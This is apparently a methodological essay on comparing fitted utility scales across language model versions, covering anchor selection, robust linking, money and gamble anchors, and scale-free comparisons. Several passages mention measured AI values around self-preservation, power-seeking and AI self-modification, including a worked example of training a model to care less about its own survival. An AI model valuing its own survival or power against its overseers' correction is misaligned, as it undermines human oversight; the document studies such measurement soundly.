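Six of the ten slopes are 2, so the median is 2. The other four all involve E. The intercept is the median, across outcomes, of the new utility minus twice the old one. This difference is 0 for A to D and −2 for E, so the median is 0. The robust link therefore has a slope of 2 and an intercept of 0, and only E departs from it. E would have distorted the link if we had used the mean of the ten slopes, which is 1.17.

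The median slope is reliable as long as more than half the pairs contain no moved outcome. If a share f of a long list has moved, about (1 − f)² of the pairs are clean, which falls below one half when f passes 29%. With the 500 outcomes of Mazeika and colleagues, the median slope is reliable with up to 146 moved outcomes. It may still be reliable with more if the wrong slopes fall on both sides of the right one. The median intercept is reliable until half the outcomes have moved.

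Real fits also contain sampling error, which makes the slopes from close pairs unreliable. The analyst should leave such pairs out or give them less weight. An outcome should count as moved only if its distance from the link is large compared with its standard error.

### How many changes the methods tolerate

Strobl and colleagues compared five ways of choosing anchors on simulated 40-question tests, with 10,000 data sets for each condition. They shifted some questions in favour of one group and counted how often each method flagged a question that hadn't shifted. A sound statistical test at the usual significance level should flag about 5% of the unshifted questions.

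With 20% of the questions shifted, four of the methods kept to that rate. The exception first tests each question against all the others, as purification does, and then keeps the four questions that look most stable. This assumes that shifts cancel out across the test, which they couldn't do here.

When 40% of the questions had shifted, that method's false alarm rate reached 25%, and it rose with the number of test takers. The method had put the zero point of the scale in the wrong place, so stable questions appeared to have moved, and more data made those apparent shifts more statistically significant. The same could happen with the large samples that language models provide. A method that adds anchors one at a time found the largest number of shifted questions, but it also raised too many false alarms in small and medium samples. The Gini index kept the false alarm rate closer to 5% and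 found more of the shifted questions than the square-root criterion did.

When 60% of the questions had shifted by the same amount, most of the methods failed because they treated the shifted questions as stable and flagged the others. Strobl and colleagues don't regard this as an error, because the answers fit equally well whichever group is called stable. When they rescored the methods, accepting either group as the stable one, most performed well again.

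When the shifts went in both directions, several older methods beat both the Gini index and the square-root criterion. One likely reason is that in the Rasch model, the best position under either criterion always lines up one question exactly. That question's sampling error then carries over into the link, whereas a larger set of anchors would average some of it out.

These percentages come from exam questions with a common unit and may not carry over to utilities. The failure when more than half of the outcomes have moved does carry over if those outcomes all shift by the same amount. If they shift by different amounts, a criterion that picks the largest group of outcomes fitting a single link could still find a stable minority, because no other group would fit one.

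### When a whole domain moves

Exam boards have some reason to expect few shifted questions, since experts write and review the questions to work for everyone. But developers retrain models to change them, and they often want the change to cover a whole subject.

Suppose the example's list has four more outcomes on the same subject as E, with old utilities of −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.5. Training lowers all five by 1, and the new version is again twice as decisive, so the four extra outcomes have new utilities of −3, −2, −1 and 1. A to D haven't changed, but they are now outnumbered five to four.

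Three of the 36 pairs have equal old utilities and give no slope. The median slope of the other 33 is still 2, which is correct. But the median intercept is now −2 instead of 0, so the five fallen outcomes look stable and A to D appear to have risen by 1 in the old version's units. Purification leads to the same wrong link. An analyst who removes the outcome with the largest apparent change at each step discards D, C, B and A in that order, which leaves the five fallen outcomes as anchors that agree perfectly. The wrong link also scores better than the correct one on all three criteria. The sum of its absolute changes and the sum of their square roots are both 4 instead of 5, and its Gini index is 0.56 instead of 0.44.

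A developer who trained the model to care less about its own survival could therefore read in the results that its concern for survival was unchanged and that it now valued everything else more. The model's choices are equally compatible with it caring less about survival and valuing everything else as before. Someone who knows what the training was for has good reason to prefer this second explanation.

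Bechger and Maris describe the rule that changed items are a minority as an opinion that no evidence could confirm or refute. They credit the psychometrician Norman Verhelst with the further objection that a minority in one test may be a majority in another. The same applies to lists of outcomes. In the example, removing the four extra outcomes reverses the conclusion about which outcomes moved, though neither model version has changed.

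There may also be no majority. Bechger and Maris compared 12-year-olds who took 15 questions of an intelligence test on a computer with others who took them on paper. The questions looked the same in both formats, but they fell into clusters of seven, five and three, so even the largest cluster contained less than half of the questions.

An analyst can partly check the assumption that few outcomes have moved. If it holds, most of the list should agree on one link. If the list splits into several sizeable groups, that counts against the assumption, and the analyst should report the link that each group implies. Agreement among a large group is weaker evidence for the assumption, because outcomes that moved together also agree. Strobl and colleagues recommend plotting the criterion for every position of the scale instead of reporting only the best one. A second peak shows that another group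 of items would support a different link.

Such a plot cannot reveal a proportional change in all the utilities, because that looks the same as a change in decisiveness. The robust link removes the change when it rescales the utilities, so no outcome stands out.

A stretch that affects most of the list is more misleading, because it makes the remaining outcomes appear to change when they haven't. Suppose training doubles the strength of the new version's preferences among 400 of 500 outcomes and leaves its preferences among the other 100 unchanged. The median slope is again 2. After linking, the distances between those 100 outcomes are half what they were, so the new version's preferences among them appear weaker.

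The assumption that few outcomes moved is most plausible after a small, targeted round of training, when the developer has some idea of what should have moved. It is much less plausible between versions trained separately from the start. Many values may still be the same in those versions, but nobody can count them without a link between the versions' scales.

### Choosing 40 anchor prompts in a study of language model safety

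Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) had to choose anchors without knowing whether any were stable. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, they asked why language models give unsafe answers more often in some languages than in others. They tested 61 configurations, each a model with particular sampling settings, on 315 harmful requests in ten languages. They repeated each request ten times, which gave about 1.9 million responses.

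Their IRT model treats a configuration's safety as its ability and splits the difficulty of answering a request safely into three parts:

difficulty = β + γ + τ

Here β is the difficulty of the request in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is the extra difficulty of this request in this language. Adding 1 to a language's γ and subtracting 1 from all its τ values has no observable effect, so the researchers needed requests whose τ was close to zero to separate γ from τ.

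They first tried purification, but it left no anchors, because a request could be stable in one language and not in another. They then dropped requests that got safe answers less than 5% or more than 95% of the time. For the rest, they computed Lord's chi-square, which compares a request's IRT parameters in two languages relative to their sampling error. They averaged it over the nine comparisons with English and used the 40 requests with the lowest averages as anchors.

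The fit held the anchors' τ close to zero without fixing it there exactly. For τ in general it used a horseshoe prior, which pulls most values towards zero but lets a few stay large. This is a Bayesian method related to penalised estimation, so the study assumed sparse change both in choosing the anchors and in the fit.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure is circular, because they computed the chi-squares before they had a common scale. As a check, they used two older methods that compare configurations with the same total score. Both ranked the requests somewhat similarly to Lord's statistic, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.24. With the more reliable method, the median chi-square was 20.0 for the anchors and 51.8 for the other candidates.

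This support is weaker than it appears. The total score includes any shifted requests, so these methods would also give misleading results if most requests shifted in the same direction. The anchors' median effect size was also close to that of the other candidates (0.056 versus 0.063). A low chi-square can mean that a request barely changed or that the data contain little information about it. Dropping the extreme requests reduces the second problem, but the similar effect sizes suggest that some of it remains.

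Zhang and colleagues got a clearer picture by simulating answers, so that they knew which requests had shifted. They then chose 40 anchors by the same rule. The table gives the share of these anchors that had shifted.

| Requests that shifted | Anchors picked at random | Lowest chi-square, shifts in both directions | Lowest chi-square, shifts in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
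| 25% | about 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% |

The rule works very well when shifts in opposite directions cancel out. When all the shifts go in the same direction, it does little better than chance at 40% and worse than chance at 50%.

The researchers also tried a mixture like the one in their own results, with 59% of shifts positive and 41% negative. Even with half the requests shifted, only 27% of the anchors were bad. But they had estimated that mixture using the anchors in question, so they call this a self-consistency check, not an independent validation.

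Choosing the anchors with the lowest chi-squares was a reasonable fallback after purification failed, and the researchers describe it as a heuristic. Of the results that depend on this choice, the ranking of requests within one language is probably the most reliable, because a wrong zero would add roughly the same amount to every τ in that language. The overall difficulty of each language is less reliable, because any shift common to the anchors is included in γ.

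For two versions of a language model, the column for shifts in one direction is more relevant, since developers usually train a model towards something. Before trusting a method, an analyst can run the same kind of test by taking the old version's fitted utilities, lowering the utility of every outcome in one domain by a fixed amount, simulating the new version's choices, and checking whether the method flags the right domain. Repeating this with larger domains shows how much of the analyst's list of outcomes can move before the method starts to flag the outcomes that stayed still.

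## How money, lotteries and combined outcomes can fix the zero and the unit

Every link so far depends on which outcomes are on the list, and adding or dropping a few can change which ones seem to have moved. An analyst can instead try to define the zero and the unit independently of the list. Zero would be the value of something that makes the world neither better nor worse, and the unit would be the value of a sum of money or a step in probability. These anchors are easier to interpret than outcomes such as a kayak or a fall in poverty, but the new version may value them differently too.

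### A "nothing changes" option

The simplest way to find a zero is to add an outcome such as "nothing changes" to the list and subtract its fitted utility from all the others. A positive utility then means the version prefers the outcome to the status quo. Suppose C in the example is this option. Its utility is then 0 in both versions, A and B are bad in both, D is good in both, and E has gone from good to neutral.

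Suppose the new version had also come to like the status quo less, so that C's new utility was −1. Setting C to zero would raise every other new utility by 1, so B would go from −1 to 0. The new version no longer minds B more than the status quo, but only because C fell, so an analyst would be wrong to conclude that B had become more acceptable.

The wording of the zero outcome also matters. With the prompts of Mazeika and colleagues, each model fills in its own background, so "nothing changes" refers to whatever state the model already believes the world is in. "You receive nothing" is more definite, but it is a natural zero only for gifts.

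### Outcomes received together

In 1957 Louis Thurstone and Lyle Jones proposed a method that needs no neutral outcome, and Ulf Böckenholt developed it further in 2004. People compare individual outcomes with pairs of outcomes received together, and one fit estimates a utility for each individual outcome and each pair.

Let v be an outcome's value measured from the true zero, and let b be the hidden shift in the fitted scale, so that u = v + b. If values add, then v(x and y) = v(x) + v(y). Replacing each v with u − b gives

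u(x and y) − b = u(x) − b + u(y) − b

and therefore

b = u(x) + u(y) − u(x and y).

If the true utility of x and y together is the sum of their separate true utilities, then adding the fitted utilities of x and y counts the shift b twice, while the fitted utility of the pair counts it once, so the difference is b. Suppose x has a fitted utility of 1.2, y has 0.7, and the two together have 1.5. Then b is 1.2 + 0.7 − 1.5 = 0.4. Measured from the true zero, the utilities are 0.8 for x, 0.3 for y and 1.1 for the pair.

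This method doesn't require any outcome to have kept its value. Suppose a new version has fitted utilities of 1.7 for x, −0.1 for y and 1.5 for the pair. The shift is now 0.1, so x is worth 1.6 and y is worth −0.2. The method finds the zero even though both outcomes have changed in value and y has gone from good to bad.

The formula does require that values add. If the pair is worth i more than the sum of its parts, the formula gives b − i instead of b, and every corrected value comes out too high by i. This i is positive for complements, such as a printer and its ink, and negative for substitutes. In the example, suppose x and y are two similar kayaks and having both is worth 0.3 less than the sum. The pair's fitted utility then falls to 1.2, the formula gives a shift of 0.7, and y appears to be worth nothing.

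Choosing unrelated outcomes avoids the obvious complements and substitutes, but not diminishing value. A second gift often adds less than the first, whatever the two gifts are, so the errors all go the same way and averaging over many pairs doesn't remove them. Bad outcomes can have the opposite effect, if a second disaster adds less harm than the first. An analyst can check for this by computing b separately from pairs of good outcomes and pairs of bad ones. If every pair is worth the same fraction r of the sum of its parts, then

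u(x and y) = r × (u(x) + u(y)) + (1 − 2r) × b

and a straight line fitted to many pairs gives both r and b.

That correction fails when r is one half, meaning that a version judges a pair by the average of its parts. People sometimes do this. In a 1998 experiment by Christopher Hsee, people who saw only one of two dinnerware sets offered less for the larger set, which contained everything in the smaller one plus some extra pieces, several of them broken. If a version averaged x and y in the first example, the pair's utility and the shift given by the formula would both be 0.95. One outcome in the pair would then always look good and the other bad, wherever the true zero was.

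A bias that is the same in both versions does limited harm to a comparison between them. A change in how the model combines outcomes is a bigger problem. If the old version tends to average the values of combined outcomes and the new one adds them, the zero will appear to move, and many outcomes may change sign even though both versions value them the same.

### The zero point in *AI Wellbeing*

The most prominent use of a zero with language models is in *AI Wellbeing* (Ren et al., Center for AI Safety, 2026), which argues that models behave as though some experiences are good for them and others bad. Ren and colleagues put pairs of conversation transcripts into a model's context, labelled to look as if the model had taken part. They then asked which experience had made it "more happy / less sad", and fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers. They tested 56 models across text, images and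 audio.

*AI Wellbeing* reports a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. The Center for AI Safety's web page for the paper lists 18 kinds of conversation, from positive personal reflection at +2.30 to attempted jailbreaks (efforts to trick a model into breaking its rules) at −1.63. Eight are positive and ten are negative, with zero falling between legal and compliance tasks, at +0.13, and nonsensical input, at −0.04. The signs at both ends of the list are much less likely to change if the zero is slightly wrong than those in the middle. If the zero were 0.4 lower, five of the ten negative categories would become positive, including tedious tasks and writing bad news.

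Ren and colleagues collected two kinds of data that bear on the zero: comparisons between bundles of options, which the method of Thurstone and Jones needs, and ratings of single experiences on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means "neither happy nor unhappy". The ratings agree only moderately with the choices, so the scale's stated neutral point doesn't settle where the zero lies. *Do bots feel bad?*, a critique by the philosopher Iwan Williams, gives the average correlation across 42 models as 0.47.

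A correlation of that size leaves the zero imprecise. For example, if a model's ratings average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 1.2, and its utilities are standardised, a rating of 4 corresponds to a utility of −0.89 when we predict ratings from utilities, but −0.20 when we predict utilities from ratings. Many experiences could fall between these two values, so their sign would depend on which prediction we use. Ren and colleagues found that their measures agreed more closely in more capable models, so the gap should be smaller for those models.

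Even a perfect match would not settle whether the midpoint of a rating scale means neutral, which researchers still dispute for people. The Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) considers where neutral lies when people rate their lives from 0 to 10. A neutral point of 5 has a principled basis, since someone at 5 is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied, but saving the life of someone below 5 can then count as a loss. A neutral point of 0 implies that no life can be bad, even one of constant agony, and any point in between can look arbitrary.

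Behaviour would be better evidence. Ren and colleagues gave models a tool for ending conversations, and the models used it more often in conversations with lower utilities. Williams considers this closer to a test of pleasure and displeasure than anything in the two other studies he examines, but he notes that the correlation was much stronger in some models than in others. A model might also end conversations that it has learned to treat as inappropriate and separately report that they made it sad. The experiment gave models no way to ask for more of a good experience.

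The correlation also gives little evidence of where zero lies, because adding a constant to every utility would leave it unchanged. To support the zero, results from the tool would have to show a change in behavior there, such as models ending conversations just below zero and continuing those just above it. The study's evidence from inside the models has the same limit. Ren and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict utilities from a model's internal activity, on 12 open models. The probes predicted preferences with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for the utilities themselves, and shifting the zero would change neither figure.

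Williams mainly objects to how the scale is interpreted, rather than to where its zero is. He argues that the results could reflect preferences, or judgements about what is valuable, rather than anything like pleasure. The question presupposes that the model can be happy or sad, which may prompt it to play a character who is. He also notes that neuroscientists have not settled whether pleasure and displeasure lie on one dimension with a zero in the middle or on two separate dimensions. If there are two, a single signed number loses information.

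The objection matters when comparing versions because a change in the character a model plays could move the zero. For example, a new version trained to sound cheerful might rate more experiences as happy even though its choices between tasks stayed the same.

*AI Wellbeing* compares models using its AI Wellbeing Index, the share of interactions that do not produce "confidently negative" experiences. The Center for AI Safety reports that larger models are consistently less happy than smaller ones in the same family. The index depends on where the zero is, and the word "confidently" may make it depend on the unit too. Suppose an experience is confidently negative if its momentary utility has at least an 80% chance of being below zero. With the noise's standard deviation set to 1, an experience with a utility of −0.5 has a 69% chance, which is below the threshold. A version with the same values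 but twice the decisiveness gives that experience a utility of −1, which raises the chance to 84% and makes it confidently negative. Since larger models tend to be more decisive, some of their apparent unhappiness could come from decisiveness alone.

Fixing the zero does not fix the unit. If every v is multiplied by 2, zero stays where it is and every sum of values still holds. A utility of +2.30 in one model can therefore represent a weaker preference than +1.15 in another, even if both zeros are right.

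### Money as a unit

Adding sums of money to the list of outcomes can supply the unit. If "you receive nothing" is 0 and "you receive $10,000" is 1, every other utility becomes a multiple of the value of $10,000. The two sums have to be the same for both versions because the value of money usually rises more slowly than the amount. A unit based on $10,000 is therefore usually less than ten times a unit based on $1,000.

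Suppose that in the example C is receiving nothing and D is receiving $10,000. D's utility is 0.5 in the old version and 1 in the new one, so dividing each version's utilities by D's puts A at −2 and B at −1 in both, while E falls from 2 to 0. This is the correct link, and its unit, the utility of receiving $10,000, has an everyday meaning.

The result depends on the new version valuing money as the old one did. Suppose training had halved the value of $10,000 to the new version, so that D's fitted utility was 0.5 instead of 1. Dividing by 0.5 would put A at −4 and B at −2, making both appear twice as bad as before. The new version would give up more money to avoid A, but the analyst could not tell from its choices whether A had become worse or money had become less valuable.

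There are two reasons to expect the utility of money to shift between versions. A language model has nothing to buy, so its preference for $10,000 may reflect what it has learned about how an assistant should answer. Developers often train that directly, so this effect could be large. A version trained on more recent text may also have learned higher prices, but this effect is small between versions released a few months apart.

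Money can also measure an outcome without any fitted utilities. The analyst varies the sum until the version chooses the money and the outcome equally often. That sum doesn't depend on decisiveness, since two options of equal utility each win half the time however noisy the choices are. Counting each unusable reply as half a vote for each option doesn't change the sum either, because the options still split the votes equally. Averaging over both orders of the options corrects for a preference for one answer letter.

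A tie between an outcome and a sum of money may not give the outcome an exact value. GPT-4o's answers tied a car with $3,000, for example, but they might also have tied it with $2,500 or $4,000.

### Gambles between a best and a worst outcome

Probability is less tied to any one good. In a standard gamble, someone chooses between an outcome x for certain and a gamble that gives a best outcome with probability p and a worst outcome otherwise. The analyst varies p until the two are equally attractive. If the person maximises expected utility, meaning that a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, then

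u(x) = p × u(best) + (1 − p) × u(worst).

Setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1 makes u(x) equal to p. Like the money method, this one uses only the point of indifference, so a more decisive version doesn't get a larger scale.

Suppose that both versions in the example maximise expected utility and that the analyst sets A at 0 and D at 1, treating them as the worst and best outcomes. Both versions are indifferent between C and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of D and A otherwise, so C is at 0.67 in both. The old version prefers E to D, so E is above 1. To place it, the analyst offers the old version a choice between D for certain and a gamble that gives E with some probability and A otherwise. The old version is indifferent when the chance of E is 0.75, so E is at 1/0.75, or 1.33.

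| Outcome | Old, A = 0 and D = 1 | New, A = 0 and D = 1 | Old, A = 0 and E = 1 | New, A = 0 and E = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| E | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

When A and D are the endpoints, only E changes. When A and E are the endpoints, the fall in E disappears and B, C and D appear to gain, just as they did when A and E were the anchors for mean/sigma. Gambles avoid the problem of noise but, like the 0–1 stretch, they require both endpoints to have kept their value.

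### Why gambles and choice noise can give different distances

A Thurstonian fit measures how reliably a version tells two outcomes apart, while a gamble measures how much risk it will accept to get one instead of the other. The two measures can differ greatly. A version asked to choose between $1,000 and $1,001 will probably pick the larger sum twenty times out of twenty, because it is plainly better. Under the half-vote rule described earlier, that puts the two sums 1.98 units apart, more than the distance from A to D in the old version. A gamble between nothing and $10,000 would put them only about a ten-thousandth of the scale apart, if the version values money in proportion to the amount.

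A list of very different outcomes has fewer such pairs, but a 10% fall in poverty and an 11% fall would raise the same problem. An analyst can test whether the two kinds of distance agree on a given list.

Mazeika and colleagues ran such a test by including lotteries among the options, fitting a utility to each, and comparing it with the probability-weighted average utility of the lottery's outcomes. The gap was smaller in more capable models. They found a similar pattern for uncertain events with no stated odds. For example, they compared the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 with an average over possible winners.

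This gives some support to using gambles as anchors, since it suggests that in the most capable models, utility distances inferred from choice noise are roughly proportional to those inferred from gambles. But the size of the gap depends on the unit, as did the standard deviations in the evidence for utility convergence. Dividing the gap by the spread of the utilities would make the models easier to compare.

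Testing whether a lottery's utility equals the weighted average of its outcomes' utilities can't determine the zero or the unit. If we add b to every utility, both sides rise by b, because the probabilities add up to 1. If we double every utility, both sides double. A pair of outcomes received together lets us find b, because the pair's utility rises by b while the sum of its two parts' utilities rises by 2b. A lottery fixes only how the distances between outcomes compare, so the analyst still has to choose two endpoints.

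The trend with capability also makes versions harder to compare. If an old version departs further from expected utility than a new one, the same gamble doesn't measure the same thing in both. Suppose both versions place an outcome exactly halfway between the endpoints, but the old version treats a stated 60% chance as if it were 50%, while the new one treats probabilities as stated. The old version will be indifferent between the outcome and a gamble with a 60% chance of the better endpoint and a 40% chance of the worse one, while the new version will be indifferent at 50%. The outcome's measured utility falls from 0.6 to 0.5, although only the handling of probabilities has changed. Before relying on gambles, an analyst should check that the two versions treat the same probabilities alike, by asking each about lotteries over sums of money or outcomes that already have fitted utilities.

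There may be no single correct unit, and a distinction Williams draws in *Do bots feel bad?* helps explain why. In standard decision theory, a utility function summarises an agent's choices, and the theory doesn't assume that any quantity inside the agent produced them. He notes that the bundle comparisons of Ren and colleagues suggest that preferences have sizes as well as an order. But if a utility only summarises choices, different kinds of choice can have different summaries, so an analyst has to say which kind the unit comes from.

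### What health economists do

Health economists have used anchored scales of this kind for decades. They value treatments in quality-adjusted life years, where a year in full health counts as 1, a year in a worse state counts as a fraction, and being dead counts as 0. Zero is a meaningful point on this scale and not simply the bottom, because some states can be worse than being dead. The worst state in the United Kingdom's first widely used set of values for the EQ-5D health questionnaire has a value of −0.594.

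Some health-state values come from standard gambles, in which a patient might accept a risk of immediate death for a chance of full health. Others come from the time trade-off, in which people say how many years in full health are as good as ten years in a poorer state. If the answer is seven, the state is worth 0.7. Both methods are hard for many respondents, so researchers also ask people to choose between pairs of health states. Those choices, like a language model's, produce a scale with an arbitrary zero and unit, which researchers then have to anchor.

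Different ways of fixing the zero and the unit can give different values from the same choices. Suppose that a fit to people's choices puts full health at 0, a moderate illness at −1.5, the worst state at −3 and being dead at −4. Both methods described here rescale full health to 1. The first includes "dead" among the options and sets it to 0, which puts the moderate illness at 0.63 and the worst state at 0.25. The second takes the worst state's value from a separate time trade-off. If that value is 0.40, the moderate illness is at 0.70 and "dead" is at 0.20. Restoring someone from the worst state to full health for ten years is then worth 7.5 quality-adjusted life years by the first method and 6 by the second.

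Donna Rowen, John Brazier and Ben van Hout compared these methods in 2015, using a questionnaire about asthma. Besides the two methods above, they tried mapping all the choice-based values onto the time trade-off values and fitting both kinds of data in one model. The two added methods use more of the time trade-off data, so they should reproduce time trade-off values more closely. This closer match makes them more accurate only if the time trade-off gives the right values.

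The fit also shows how moving an anchor changes the other values. Suppose people come to fear death less, so that "dead" rises from −4 to −3.5, while their preferences between health states stay the same. With "dead" as an anchor, every illness now looks worse. The value of the moderate illness falls from 0.63 to 0.57, and that of the worst state falls from 0.25 to 0.14.

The same could happen with a language model if an analyst set permanent shutdown to 0 and a developer trained the new version to mind shutdown less. Health economists can accept this dependence on death because they want to weigh better health against longer life, and a change in how people view death is relevant to that. Someone looking for value shifts across a whole list has no such reason to prefer one anchor.

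It is safer to use several kinds of anchor and compare the slopes they give. In the example, if a sum of money and a pair of gamble endpoints had all kept their values, both the money and the gambles would give a slope of 0.5 from the new scale to the old. If money gave 1 and the gambles gave 0.5, at least one anchor must have moved, or the versions must treat risk differently. Agreement between different kinds of anchor is stronger evidence that they kept their values than agreement among anchors of one kind, because there is no obvious reason for a change in how a version values money to match a change in how it values the endpoints of a gamble.

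## What can be compared without a common scale

Some comparisons between two versions need no anchors, because their results don't depend on the zero or the unit. Measurement theory has a rule for recognising them. A claim about a scale is meaningful only if it stays true, or stays false, under every permitted change of the numbers. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" fails this test. Temperatures of 20 and 10 degrees Celsius are 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit, so the ratio falls from 2 to 1.36. "The temperature rose twice as much today as yesterday" passes, because converting to Fahrenheit multiplies both rises by 1.8.

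With two versions of a language model, we may multiply the old version's utilities by one positive number and the new version's by another, and add a different constant to each. The table shows how this rule applies to several measures from the example.

| Measure | Old version | New version | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| E's utility | 1 | 0 | zero and unit |
| Gap from C to D | 0.5 | 1 | unit |
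| E's utility divided by D's | 2 | 0 | zero |
| E's rank | first | tied for second | neither |
| (E − C)/(C − A) | 1 | 0 | neither |
| (D − B)/(C − A) | 1 | 1 | neither |
| Probability of choosing E over C | 0.84 | 0.50 | neither |

A measure that satisfies the rule can still be hard to interpret. If it changes, more than the zero or unit of the scale has changed, but the measure may not show which outcome's utility changed.

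### Ranks and reversed pairs

The old version ranks the outcomes E, D, C, B, A from best to worst. The new version ranks D first, C and E tied for second, then B and A. E dropped because its value fell. This moved D up from second to first and C from third to a tie for second, although neither changed in value.

Counting pairs is more precise. Of the ten pairs, the new version reverses one (it now prefers D to E), turns another into a tie (C and E), and keeps the order of the other eight. Both changed pairs include E, but they could have changed either because E fell or because C and D rose.

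In a limited sample of answers, some pairs will appear to reverse by chance. If a version's true probability of choosing x over y is 55%, it will choose y more often than x in about a quarter of samples of twenty answers. An analyst should count a reversal only if both versions' preferences are clearly distinguishable from a tie.

Ranks also don't show changes too small for one outcome to pass another. If E had lost 0.4 in the old version's units instead of 1, it would still be first and no pair would have reversed. On a long list, the number of places an outcome moves depends on how many others have utilities close to its own. Suppose 500 utilities follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An outcome that falls from 0 to -0.1 drops below about 20 others, but one that falls from 2 to 1.9 drops below only three.

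A high correlation between two rankings can hide many changes in order. Trhlik and colleagues compared rankings of 50 outcomes across writing contexts using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation averaged 0.96, yet 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The correlation stays high if outcomes that are far apart, such as nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, keep their order, even when many closely ranked outcomes swap places. When only outcomes about human life were compared, the correlation for one model, Qwen3-30B, was just 0.42 between its two least similar contexts.

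Specific reversals are often more informative than the overall figure. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a single death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts. This result depends only on the order of outcomes, so it holds regardless of where each context's utility scale has its zero or how large its unit is.

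### Ratios of differences

Ratios of differences can be compared without a link between the scales. Adding a constant to every utility leaves the differences unchanged, and multiplying every utility by the same number changes both differences in a ratio by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. In the example, (E − C)/(C − A) falls from 1 to 0, so at least one of A, C and E has moved relative to the others. The ratio (D − B)/(C − A) stays at 1, as we would expect if A, B, C and D had all kept their values.

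The gap in the denominator serves as the unit of measurement, so choosing it raises the same problem as choosing anchors. If we use the gap from A to E, then (D − C)/(E − A) rises from 0.25 to 0.5 in the new version. This ratio doubles on every possible scale, but concluding that the gap from C to D doubled requires assuming that the gap from A to E stayed the same. As with anchors, a wide gap is more reliable than a narrow one.

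Ratios also depend more on the fit than ranks do, because the distances between utilities depend on the curve that the random-utility model assumes for the noise. With normal noise, choice probabilities of 0.691 and 0.977 correspond to gaps of 0.5 and 2, so the second gap is 4 times the first. Under the Bradley-Terry curve, the same probabilities give a second gap 4.7 times the first. Both model versions therefore need to be fitted with the same curve, and a result that disappears under the other curve is weak evidence of a value shift.

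### Correlations

Pearson's correlation also passes the test. Its value of 0.83 in the example shows that the versions differ by more than a linear map, but it doesn't show which utilities changed. Suppose E had kept its value and A had risen to 0 on the new scale, so that the new utilities were 0, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The correlation would again be 0.83, even though something bad, rather than something good, would have become neutral to the new version.

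The correlation also depends on which outcomes are on the list. Adding F, with its stable utilities of 3 and 6, raises it from 0.83 to 0.96, although E has fallen just as far. A high correlation across a list that includes extreme outcomes is therefore weak evidence that values in the middle have stayed the same.

Correlating each version's utilities with a fixed outside score gives more information. Mazeika and colleagues labelled their outcomes by how much power each would give an AI, then correlated the labels with each model's utilities. In the example, suppose E is the only outcome that gives an AI power, so E scores 1 and the others score 0. The correlation is 0.71 for the old version and 0.20 for the new one. Since the score is the same for both versions, the drop shows that E has fallen relative to the other outcomes, though this could be because the others rose.

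### Choice probabilities

An analyst can also subtract one version's choice probabilities from the other's without using utilities. This needs no link, but the differences reflect changes in decisiveness as well as changes in preference. In the example, the six pairs without E all become more one-sided, by 7 to 15 percentage points, although none of the options in them changed in value.

If the probability of choosing one option over another moves further from one half on the same side, the model may only have become more decisive. If it crosses one half, the model's preference has reversed, which a change in decisiveness alone can't cause. A move towards one half without crossing it is ambiguous for a single pair, but less so if most other pairs have moved away from one half, as they have here.

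A developer who wants to know how often a new version will choose differently needs the change in probability, whatever its cause. The utilities matter for explaining why the choices changed.

### How exchange rates cancel the zero and the unit

An exchange rate is the number of units of one good that a model treats as worth one unit of another. To compute it, Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to outcomes such as "N units of X", where X might be lives saved in a particular country. They then fitted a curve to each good:

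U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln(1) is 0, b_X is the utility of one unit of X. The slope a_X measures how much utility further units add, with each doubling of N adding about 0.69 × a_X.

To find how many units of X are worth one unit of another good Y, we set the two utilities equal:

a_X ln(N) + b_X = b_Y

N = e^((b_Y − b_X)/a_X)

Suppose both slopes are 1, b_X is 0 and b_Y is 0.7. One unit of Y is then worth e^0.7, or about 2, units of X. If we double all the parameters, the exponent is 1.4/2, which is still 0.7. If we instead add 5 to every utility, the exponent is (5.7 − 5)/1, which is also 0.7. The rate is the same on every scale, so we can compare the old and new versions' rates directly.

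The calculation can reveal a change that comparing the raw numbers would miss. Suppose that in the new version b_X and b_Y are still 0 and 0.7, but both slopes have risen to 2. The gap between one unit of X and one unit of Y is still 0.7, but one unit of Y is now worth only e^0.35 ≈ 1.4 units of X.

The exponent is another ratio of differences. The numerator is the difference in utility between one unit of Y and one unit of X, and the denominator is the utility gained when the quantity of X grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. So a rate can change between versions because utility rises more steeply with quantity in the later one, even if the difference between single units stays the same.

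### What does not cancel

The rate depends on the assumed curve. With a logarithmic curve, going from one life to two adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If a model's utilities level off sooner than a logarithmic curve does, the fitted curves can cross at the wrong quantity. Mazeika and colleagues report that the curve often fits very well, and they excluded goods with a mean squared error above 0.05.

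That cut-off depends on the unit. If both fits set the noise to 1, a version that is twice as decisive has utilities twice as large, which makes the squared errors four times as large. A good with a squared error of 0.03 in the old version would have one of 0.12 in the new version, and the analyst would drop it from the new version's results even though its exchange rates hadn't changed. A measure of fit relative to the spread of the utilities, such as the share of variance explained, avoids this.

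If the two goods have different slopes, the rate depends on the quantity. Suppose X has a slope of 1 and Y has a slope of 0.5, with b_X at 0 and b_Y at 0.7 as before. One unit of Y is worth two of X, but 100 units of Y are worth only 20 of X. When the quantities are equal, the model prefers Y up to four units and X above that.

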